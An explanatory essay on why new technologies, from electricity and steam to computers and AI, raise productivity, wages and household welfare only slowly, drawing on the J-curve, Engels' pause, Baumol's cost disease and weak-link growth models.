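In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a mismatch that became known as the Solow paradox. US output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Meanwhile, the world market for information technology grew almost twice as fast as the world economy.

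David answered that it was too early to judge. In 1900, 21 years after Edison's light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, and, according to the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric light. An economist who judged electricity by the statistics of 1900 would have missed nearly all of its effects. In 1990, the same 21 years had passed since Intel's memory chip of 1969.

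Another, simpler explanation is that businesses did not yet have many computers. In 1979 computers provided only 0.56% of the services that American firms got from their equipment. David and Wright estimate that even by the late 1980s the economy was computerised only to about the same extent that factories had been electrified at the start of the century. So few computers could not have raised national productivity much, however well firms used them.

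The gains appeared after 1995. According to official estimates made shortly afterwards, output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5% a year from 1995 to 1998, compared with 1.5% in the first half of the decade. Better scheduling of production and deliveries probably helped. Makers of durable goods such as cars and appliances cut their inventories relative to sales by about a quarter between the early 1990s and 1998. Part of the acceleration came from an economic boom, though economists disagreed about how much.

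The surge in productivity growth ended around 2004. In the lecture slides *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) reports that growth then slowed in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia, it fell from 2.2% to 1.2% a year. This happened even though computers became much faster and cheaper over the same period and most people in those countries acquired a smartphone. Whatever firms gained by reorganising around computers in the 1990s raised growth for about a decade, but not permanently.

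Evidence from individual firms links the gains more closely to organisation. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994 and found that computers contributed up to five times as much to productivity growth over five to seven years as they did over one year. This is consistent with firms needing time to adapt. In research with Timothy Bresnahan, they also found that computers were more valuable in firms that gave employees more control over their own work. These studies do not prove that reorganisation caused the gains, because well-managed firms may be better at both using computers and organising work.

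Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, gave Global News an example from bookselling. Barnes & Noble used the internet to track its inventory and help customers find books on its shelves, while Amazon used it to sell books in an entirely different way. The reorganisation happened in a new company and reached the public as customers left the old one. A technology can therefore change how people shop before every established firm has learned to use it well.

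### The productivity J-curve

Even when firms do reorganise, official statistics may misjudge the results. When a company buys a computer, statisticians count it as an investment that will be useful for years. But when the company then pays its staff to redesign their work around the computer, statisticians usually count the wages as an ordinary running cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this can distort measured productivity in opposite directions at different times.

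Early on, employees spend hours developing new procedures, and the statistics include those hours but not the procedures, so measured productivity is too low. Later, the procedures help produce more goods, but nobody counts them as an input, so the extra output looks like pure productivity growth. On a graph, measured productivity first dips below the true level and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

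Suppose a company's only cost is the $100,000 a year it pays each of its 100 employees, and it sells $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten employees stop making goods and redesign the work around a new technology. Sales fall to $9 million a year, but each year the ten create new procedures worth $1 million, the same as their pay. In the third year the ten go back to making goods, and with the new procedures sales rise to $12.6 million. The procedures are now an input, as a machine would be, and a year's use of them is worth $0.5 million.

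Official productivity is sales divided by wages. Corrected productivity also counts the new procedures as output in the years employees create them, and the value of their use as an input in the year the company uses them.

| Year | Official calculation ($ million) | Official productivity | Corrected calculation ($ million) | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 ÷ 10 | 100 | 10 ÷ 10 | 100 |
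| 1 | 9 ÷ 10 | 90 | (9 + 1) ÷ 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 9 ÷ 10 | 90 | (9 + 1) ÷ 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 12.6 ÷ 10 | 126 | 12.6 ÷ (10 + 0.5) | 120 |

The official figures show a 10% fall and then a 40% jump, while the corrected ones show no change for two years and then a 20% rise. But the correction changes only the measurement, and the company's customers still get fewer goods in the first two years. A hidden investment may explain why a new technology has not yet improved daily life, but households have to wait for its benefits.

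Suppose instead that the project fails and sales merely return to $10 million in the third year. The procedures were worthless, so the company was wrong to value them at $1 million a year, and the official figure of 90 was right. During the first two years, nobody could tell from sales and wages whether the project would succeed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In a 2018 draft that also covered research spending, they put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. The two figures imply that official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. The error is substantial, but correcting it would not come close to turning the slowdown after 2004 into a boom.

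Their method infers the value of the hidden assets largely from what investors pay for companies that own the visible ones. If investors are too hopeful about a technology, its correction will be too large. This matters for AI, where share prices already reflect expectations of large future profits.

### Looking for a J-curve in AI

Someone who expects gains from AI can use the J-curve to explain away almost any lack of results, by saying that the investment is still under way. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a method for scoring how much companies could gain from AI, calls the J-curve the "definitive answer" to the question of where the returns are. But it assumes the curve without testing for it. In its model, a company bears the costs in the first 12 to 18 months, and the benefits emerge over 24 to 42 months.

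Those dates at least make the claim testable. On that schedule, a company that began in January 2023 should have seen most of its gains by the middle of 2026. But according to the index, the lag can also last 20 to 30 years for major technologies, so disappointing results from ChatGPT's successors would not count against the claim until the 2040s or later. David and Wright warned against this use of history in 1999. They wrote that the history of electricity could show it was too soon to be disappointed by computers, but not that a surge had to follow.

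So far, real data offer only limited evidence of a J-curve for AI. In their 2018 draft, which predates generative AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hidden investment in AI had a small but growing effect on measured productivity. The most direct recent evidence is a 2025 study of US Census Bureau data on AI in industry. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the study found that production fell at first and that most firms later improved. This pattern matches the shape of a J-curve, but lost production is not the same as hidden investment. A firm whose new system disrupts its assembly line for six months may simply have produced less, without building anything of value that the productivity figures missed.

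*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* also places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of a J-curve. It argues that software companies have bought the tools but have not yet developed good enough ways to specify what they want and check what they get. This diagnosis is plausible and identifies a specific missing investment. It would be wrong if companies adopted those practices and still saw no improvement.

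Experiments with individual workers show that AI can save time before a firm reorganises. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports productivity gains of about 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower in studies of ordinary use. Traditional companies often changed little in how they organised work, even when individual employees became more productive. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, so they are weaker evidence about work that depends on colleagues and on knowledge of the firm.

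The early gains from AI are larger than those in the first electric factories, where attaching a new motor to an old shaft might save less than 1% of costs. A worker who finishes a report 25% faster saves time even if the office stays the same. But the firm gains less if the report then waits a week for approval, and it would have to reorganize the work to remove that wait.

Companies that report large profits from AI are three times as likely as others to have redesigned their work from end to end. Ming Lu, an adviser to the investment firm KKR, cites this finding from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in the Fortune commentary *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026). It fits the history of electricity, but the profits could also have led to the redesign, since a company already profiting from AI has more money and more reason to redesign its work. A better test would follow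 similar firms that adopted the same AI system at the same time and compare those that redesigned their work with those that did not. Researchers would state in advance how many years the gains should take.

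## What past technologies did to wages and home life

Higher output does not by itself raise wages or shorten housework. In early nineteenth-century Britain, output per worker grew for decades while workers could buy little more with their pay. American city homes gained running water, electric light and refrigerators between 1870 and 1940, but people still spent much of the week on housework. Nuclear weapons and Moon rockets barely changed household routines.

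### Engels' pause

Economists call the years from about 1790 to 1840 in Britain "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Engels complained that manufacturers grew rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen largely agreed in *Engels' pause* (2009). He estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which measure what pay will buy, rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

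| Period | Growth in output per worker (% a year) | Growth in real wages (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen blames a shortage of capital. A weaver who can mind two looms instead of one makes twice as much cloth only if somebody buys the second loom. After 1800 the new inventions had spread so widely that the whole economy was short of machines, mills and houses. Their owners could earn more from them, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%. The owners invested part of their profits. By the middle of the century the supply of capital had caught up, and from then on wages rose with output.

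The formal version adapts a growth model that Robert Solow, the economist of the computer paradox, published in 1956:

Y = f(AL, K, T)

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + Iₜ − 0.024Kₜ₋₁

Here Y is output, L the number of workers, K capital and T land. A rises as inventions make each worker more productive, and 0.024 is the share of capital that wears out each year. In Solow's version, investment (I) is a fixed share of all income. In Allen's, it depends on the income of property owners, so the country can build capital faster only if more of its income goes to them, which makes the pause part of growth.

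Allen also ran the model with productivity growth held at its slow pre-industrial rate, and found no economic growth and no change in inequality. When he removed population growth instead, wages nearly kept up with output, because Britain no longer had to equip a growing workforce.

Other historians blame bad luck and bad policy. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and until 1846 the Corn Laws taxed imported grain. Infobae's *El apocalipsis del empleo a lo largo de la historia* (2026) concludes that politicians did the damage, not machines. Allen says his model reproduces the pause without any of these events, so they aren't needed to explain it, though they may still have contributed. If a capital shortage caused the pause, the same thing could happen with any later invention that needs enormous investment, whereas the grain tax was one country's policy.

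### How far wages really lagged

Allen's 12% comes from Charles Feinstein's wage index in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). Feinstein also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life. On that broader measure, the average working-class family was less than 15% better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

Gregory Clark, the best-known optimist about wages during industrialization, followed builders' pay over eight centuries in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) and found no trend in real wages before 1800. But in 2010 he published estimates that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, at least as fast as output per worker. If he is right, there was no pause in wage growth over that period.

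Much of the disagreement is about prices. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen combined what he considered the best parts of both men's price indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. With these prices, real earnings rose 18% over the same sixty years. Clark also believes output grew slowly, partly because he thinks property income was already high in 1801. Allen objects that Clark used the rents on new leases, and that during the wartime inflation these rose ahead of the rents most tenants paid.

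*Unreal wages?* (2019), by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, argues that estimates based on day wages understate workers' annual earnings during the Industrial Revolution. Their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840. They credit growth to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more. But working more days can raise a family's annual earnings without raising what an hour's pay will buy, so the larger gain in their series is weaker evidence of an easier life than it first appears.

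In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Nicholas Crafts compares Allen's wage data with newer estimates of national output. Between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9% and real earnings by 27.1%, so wages lagged, but much less than Allen's headline figures suggest. Crafts also disputes the claim that workers' share of national income collapsed. Allen's estimate of that share falls from 55.8% in 1800 to 49.0% in 1840, whereas Crafts's rises slightly, to 59.2%.

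The reason is that a worker and her employer care about different prices. Suppose a mill pays a woman ten shillings a week, the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. She can buy no more bread than before, but the mill has to sell twice as much cloth to pay her. Labour's share of income depends on the employer's side of this:

labour's share = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

In this formula w is the money wage, p is the average price of everything the country produces, and Y/L is output per worker. Allen had to use the cost of living in place of p because historians had not yet compiled a good series for p. Crafts finds that profits rose from 17.2% of income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landlords.

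Crafts's figures are probably the better guide to who received the money, but they are less encouraging about daily life, which depends on what wages could buy. In 1820, half a century after the major patents for spinning machines and steam engines, the average worker's earnings bought only 11.6% more than in 1770, a gain of about 0.2% a year.

Even this small gain was unusual, because the population was growing much faster than before. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries such growth would have cut real wages by about 25%. The new technology may therefore have helped workers a great deal by preventing a fall in their living standards, though families had no way to see how much worse off they would have been without it.

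Some trades also fared very differently from the average. Spinning machines made handloom weavers prosperous by giving them plenty of yarn, and their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms replaced them. By 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, and their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. But the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

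The journalist Sarah O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, doubts that historical wage data can settle what AI will do to workers. The data are patchy, and Britain during the industrial revolution had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. She adds that many of the bitterest conflicts of the time were about health, working hours, child labour and independence, which wage data don't measure.

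### Steam before the railways

Wages grew slowly partly because productivity did. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800, and 0.02 points from then until 1830. By 1830, steam had made the average British worker about 1% more productive. Between 1850 and 1870 it added 0.38 points a year, or nearly 8% in two decades, and about two-thirds of that came from railways.

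| Year | Steam power in Britain (horsepower) | Water power (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

According to Infobae, all the steam engines in Britain in 1830 together had about as much power as 1,000 modern cars. Watt's low-pressure engines burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with five. High-pressure engines required stronger boilers and a better theory of heat, so a water wheel remained the sensible choice for many mills.

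Crafts's estimates leave out indirect effects, such as inventions that steam made possible elsewhere. Before 1850 these effects were probably small, because inventors had first designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. Most people also worked in trades that the famous inventions had barely reached. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers.

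### The American home, 1870 to 1940

American homes changed far more in seventy years than British wages had over the same length of time. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon describes a typical home of 1870, where women and children carried in water and fuel and carried out ashes and waste. Gordon has cited an estimate that a North Carolina housewife in the 1880s fetched water eight to ten times a day, walking 148 miles and carrying about 35 tons of water over a year.

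In the 1940 census, about 94% of homes in American towns and cities had running water and about 96% had electric light. About 44% of all American homes had a mechanical refrigerator, which hardly anyone had owned twenty years earlier. A city woman born in 1870 could have grown up hauling water and retired in a house with taps, a flush toilet and an electric iron.

In 1940 fewer than a third of farmhouses had electric light and fewer than a fifth had running water. Private power companies saw little profit in building miles of line for a handful of customers. In 1935, when about one farm in ten had electricity, the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. Most of the remaining farms got power over the next twenty years. Many farmhouses couldn't have running water until they had electricity,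 because a private well needed an electric pump.

Rising pay helped families buy the goods that the new networks made useful. American factory wages had risen steeply by the 1920s, unlike British wages during the pause. Rapid change at work did not always hold pay down. Infobae notes that in the mid-twentieth century, American output per head grew by 2.5% a year and workers at times moved between industries and occupations at more than twice today's rate, yet many people remember the period for its rising wages.

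### Why housework took so long to shrink

American labour productivity rose eightfold in the twentieth century, according to NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*. Over the same period, families came to want much more from housework. If their wants had stayed the same and housework had become more efficient at the same rate as other labour, the chores of 1900 would have taken an eighth of the time by 2000.

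In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey linked old time diaries to modern surveys to estimate how many hours people spent on housework.

| Change in weekly hours of housework | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1965 | About 6 fewer | |
| 1965–2005 | About 12 fewer | |
| 1900–2005 | About 18 fewer | About 13 more |

Over more than a century, the average woman and man together cut their housework by about five hours a week. Across the whole population, including children and the retired, housework per person rose slightly.

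The timing suggests that appliances were not the main reason women's housework hours fell. Running water, electricity, washing machines and refrigerators had reached most American homes by 1965, but women's hours had fallen only a little by then. Their hours fell more than three times as fast each year after 1965, when many more women took paid jobs and men did more at home. Appliances may still have made it possible for women to take those jobs.

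In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained that many household inventions replaced work that men, children or servants used to do, rather than the mother's own work. An iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, so a husband had less to chop, but his wife still cooked. The stove's several hot surfaces also encouraged more elaborate meals. Once families owned washing machines, they washed clothes more often and sent less to laundries or washerwomen. When mothers had cars, shops stopped delivering groceries, and mothers took on the driving too.

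NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008) explains that Ramey's definition of housework includes shopping and the care of children and elderly relatives. The totals count an hour at the washtub the same as an hour helping a child to read, so they don't measure how tiring or pleasant the work was. They do show that a machine can shorten each task without giving its owner much free time, if she then does the task more often or takes on another. Families still gained cleaner clothes and better meals, and the work surely became easier for the housewife who had carried water 148 miles a year.

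### The bomb, the Moon and Concorde

Some of the twentieth century's most famous inventions changed what governments could do without changing how households ran. Nuclear weapons transformed military strategy after 1945. Families paid for them in taxes and lived with the fear of war, but the weapons had no household use. Nuclear reactors did supply homes with electricity, but it worked the same as electricity from coal.

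Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody else did for at least the next fifty years. The flights brought the United States prestige and gave scientists many rock samples. Uncrewed satellites affected ordinary people far more, because they improved weather forecasts, relayed television and eventually helped drivers navigate. People needed only a receiver to benefit, and these became cheap.

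Supersonic flight had few paying customers. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but it had room for only roughly 100 passengers, and its fuel bill kept fares high. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which closed most American routes to Concorde. Larger, slower jets such as the Boeing 747 did much more to make foreign holidays affordable.

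David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of the twentieth century organised by invention misjudge technology because they dwell on what was new and neglect what people used. His examples include corrugated iron, which roofed much of the poor world's housing, and the bicycle, which factories were still making in larger numbers than cars at the end of the twentieth century. The German army used more horses in the Second World War than in the First. Steam, too, was more important in 1900 than in 1800, in total and relative to other sources of power, as Crafts's horsepower figures confirm.

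Edgerton also asks what people would have used if a technology had not existed. Concorde's passengers would have taken an ordinary jet and arrived a few hours later, while a city family without water mains would have gone back to the pump. By this test, a dull technology can matter far more than a brilliant one, though the test requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. It is also hard to apply to nuclear weapons, whose largest effect may have been to prevent wars.

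### What brought an invention into the home

The technologies that changed American homes usually arrived as physical things a family could afford, but low prices were not enough. A Lancashire family in 1830 could buy cheap cotton cloth and still spend most of its wages on bread, so it also needed higher pay or cheaper food. A farmer in 1930 might have had the money for an electric iron but no electricity to run it, because he could not build a power line alone.

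Law affected each of these cases. The Corn Laws kept bread expensive until Parliament repealed them. The US government lent farmers the money for power lines and barred Concorde from flying at full speed over land. None of these decisions required new technology. The examples are few and historians chose them with hindsight, so they cannot show how much each factor matters, but they suggest that the quality of an invention is a poor guide to when households will benefit.

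Lambert thinks AI is at a disadvantage because most of its benefits are indirect, unlike the household goods of earlier industrial revolutions. AI may help discover new medicines, but a patient whose family doctor prescribes a cure has little reason to credit OpenAI or Anthropic.

Indirect benefits can still be very large. In the early twentieth century, American cities began to filter and chlorinate their water, and far fewer people died of typhoid. Parents could not tell which of their children clean water had saved. A medicine discovered with AI could likewise change a family's life without their noticing, so Lambert's contrast better explains how people judge a technology than how much it helps them.

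Their judgement matters because voters and governments can slow a technology down. Lambert writes that if AI's leaders expect something like Engels' pause, the people who do not benefit are right to push back. He fears that AI could stall as American nuclear power did. For about three decades after the late 1970s, American utilities started no reactors that they went on to complete, although households could have used the electricity without buying anything new.

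## Why automating much of thinking may raise output only modestly

Even if no voter objected to AI and every firm had reorganised to use it, output might rise far less than AI's abilities suggest, because most production also needs things that thinking can't supply.

A hypothetical heating company has two employees. One diagnoses faulty boilers and the other repairs them. Each job takes an hour. Then the company gets an AI that diagnoses any boiler instantly and for free. It still repairs only eight boilers in an eight-hour day, because the fitter works no faster. If the diagnostician retrains as a second fitter, the company can repair sixteen, but improving the AI's diagnoses can't raise that number.

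Repair is the weak link here. It is a necessary task that nobody has automated, and it limits the output of the whole process. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. According to Conversable Economist, he was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle.

When AI automates part of a job, the people who do the remaining tasks, the weak links, can benefit. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and Jones thinks that automating even 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its pay. He expects pay to fall in jobs that AI can do entirely, which may include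 driving for Uber.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories now need far less labour to make almost anything. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or musicians would find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

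Suppose 100 workers can each make one shirt or give one haircut an hour, and households want equal numbers of both, so 50 people do each job. If a machine lets each shirtmaker produce ten shirts an hour, nine workers can make 90 shirts while the other 91 give 91 haircuts, and output rises by about 80%. If the machine could make a million shirts an hour, nearly everyone would cut hair, and output would still only double. After that, output could grow only as fast as barbers improved.

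Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They suggested that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Computers have followed this pattern so far. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became cheap faster than firms found uses for it. Average income per person kept growing by about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. However, computers of the 1990s could not do the work that computing made scarce, such as choosing which calculation to run, whereas a sufficiently general AI might.

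### The weak-link formula

How much automation raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, as in the heating company, extra diagnoses are useless without more repairs. When σ is between zero and one, they help a little. When σ is one or above, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of another.

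Suppose that AI takes over tasks that now account for a share s of the economy's spending, and performs X times as much of them. Everything else stays the same. If Y₀ is output before the change and Y₁ is output after it, then

(Y₁/Y₀)^(−r) = s·X^(−r) + (1 − s), where r = (1 − σ)/σ.

When σ is below one, r is positive, so X^(−r) shrinks towards zero as X grows. If AI can do an unlimited amount of its tasks, that term disappears and leaves (Y₁/Y₀)^(−r) = 1 − s. Raising both sides to the power −1/r gives the weak-link formula:

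Y₁/Y₀ = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

If s is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the exponent is −0.25 and output rises by 19%. If σ is 0.5 instead, the exponent is −1 and output doubles. The table gives the increase in output for other values. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labour earns about a third of national income.

| Elasticity (σ) | Unlimited software (s = 2%) | Unlimited cognitive labour (s = one-third) | Half of all spending (s = 50%) |
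|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

If σ is low, further improvements in AI soon add little to output. With σ at 0.2 and s at 0.5, doubling the amount of automated work raises output by 17%, and making it unlimited adds only two more percentage points. With σ at 0.5, doubling it raises output by 33%, a third of the gain from unlimited automated work.

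Charles Jones's reported figure of 19% for replacing all cognitive labour fits the formula under two sets of assumptions. Conversable Economist describes cognitive labour as half of economic inputs, which gives 19% if σ is 0.2. The March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti uses a share of one-third and a σ of 0.3, which also gives 19%, although the paper prints 18%. The first pair is perhaps more likely to be the source of Jones's figure, because Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about his recent work, reports an elasticity of 0.2.

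The estimated gain in output depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, and automating much of thinking raised output by 50% in their thought experiment. Two months later they lowered σ to 0.3, and most of the gain disappeared. They defend 0.3 with studies of how easily machines replace workers across the economy, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They regard those values as upper limits for substitution between tasks. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the elasticity in an economy where AI does most of the thinking.

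The 19% estimate also leaves out any work that people replaced by AI would do in other jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive workers earn half of all pay. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those jobs would double. With σ at 0.3 and the same machinery, output would rise by about 48%. A 55-year-old accountant may never become a good electrician, so the gain in the first decade would probably be smaller. But over a generation young people could train for different jobs, so 19% looks too low as a long-run estimate.

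### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation had advanced. No official statistics record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each of several industries. An AI model then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines performed about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

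Jones and Tonetti combined these judgements with government data on output, labour and capital. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity since then. Most of the benefit of automation came after machines took over a task, as they kept getting better at it.

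Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage for machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, so their account of the past depends heavily on that estimate.

Their forecast adds a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth speeds up only slowly because the tasks people still do hold back the production of both goods and ideas. In the January version, output per person is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13%. These gains come on top of ordinary growth, which would itself nearly double incomes by 2060.

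The March version also compares three long-run futures. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but eventually falls to around 0.5% a year if they can never do 3% of tasks. In the third, people's share of tasks keeps shrinking without reaching zero, and growth keeps rising. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years. If so, economists could not tell from even several decades of growth data whether AI's effects are delayed or permanently limited.

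Jones still thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. When he and Tonetti assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In a similar scenario in Jones's May 2026 slides, growth rises to 13% by 2040.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that little in the January version is specific to AI, and that an economist could have built it ten years ago. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas Coey expects researchers to concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, because the rewards there are greatest. This must be partly right. But hospitals and schools have faced rising labour costs for decades, and no one has yet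 built machines that can nurse or teach. Some weak links remain because they are hard to automate, even when the reward is large.

Coey also suggests treating AI as a workforce that grows as companies invest in it. Human labour grows slowly, and in Jones and Tonetti's model this is the main restraint on output. Extra AI workers could remove that restraint wherever they can do the scarce task. Coey thinks this is already happening in software engineering, but it doesn't help with work on boilers, where AI can't do the scarce task.

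He also suggests modeling ideas about AI separately from other ideas, so that AI can speed up its own improvement. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them, and he offers no forecast of his own.

### Models in which growth takes off

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, published a model in 2025 that allows much faster growth. In the model, called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), companies invest in computing power, which allows AI to take over more tasks. The extra output pays for still more computing power. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI does about 30% of tasks.

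Such growth can occur despite weak links, at least for a while. If AI could do an unlimited amount of the work that accounts for 30% of spending, and σ is 0.5, the weak-link formula gives a total gain of 43%. Spread over two years, that is about 20% a year. If σ is 0.3, the total gain is only 17%, less than one year of growth at that pace. In either case, the fast growth ends unless AI takes over more tasks, or more people and machines move to the remaining tasks.

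The models differ most in how fast AI takes over work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets σ at 0.5, the same value as in the January model by Charles Jones and Tonetti. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, published the paper. In its extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, compared with 4% above trend by 2040 in the January model. AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 in this scenario, while the January model assumes automation continues at its pace since 1950. Two milder scenarios give gains of 8.3% and 1.6%. The paper gives no estimate of how likely each scenario is.

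Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030. AI helps scientists produce ideas, but experiments and other physical tasks still slow them down. Korinek and colleagues think their productivity estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

An economist can therefore accept that AI will improve rapidly and still expect little extra growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement among experts came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The years since 1950 are a sensible guide if AI spreads from one kind of task to the next, as earlier machines did, but a poor one if a single system can learn most jobs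 at once.

### Weak links in a household budget

Weak links can also limit how much a household gains. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of consumer spending for 2023, four categories made up about 71% of the average household's budget, and most of that spending was on physical goods and services.

| Category | Share of household spending | Work that AI could make cheaper | What would still be scarce |
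|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 33% | Building designs, mortgage paperwork | Land, materials, construction |
| Transport | 17% | Insurance claims, timetables | Vehicles, fuel, roads |
| Food | 13% | Stock control, menu planning | Crops, kitchens, delivery |
| Health care | 8% | Diagnosis, medical records | Nursing, surgery, drug trials |

Health care makes up 8% of household spending but nearly 18% of the US economy, because employers and governments pay most of the bill.

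Suppose that thinking makes up a fifth of the cost of everything in these four categories, AI makes that part free, and companies pass on the whole saving. A household that spends $77,000 a year would save about $11,000. Most families would welcome the money, but they could still have the same house, car and commute.

The saving could also be smaller. If everyone in a popular city has more money and the number of homes stays the same, buyers and tenants will bid up housing costs, and much of the gain will go to property owners. The family would then spend a larger share of its budget on housing, which AI had improved least.

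The economist Eli Dourado made a similar argument in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023). He thinks rules and physical limits, rather than a shortage of intelligence, hold back the largest parts of the economy, including housing, transport and health care. An AI may design an apartment block in an afternoon, but it can't build one where the zoning code allows only detached houses. A drug that AI discovers in a week may still need years of trials, partly because the law requires them and partly because doctors have to wait to see how the drug affects patients.

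Dourado's argument is strong for the near future, but one of the two kinds of limit can be removed. A city council can change its zoning code, and cheaper construction would give builders and tenants more reason to demand it. The supply of land in central London, however, is fixed. His argument therefore supports a long delay for goods limited by rules, and a lasting limit only for goods limited by physical scarcity.

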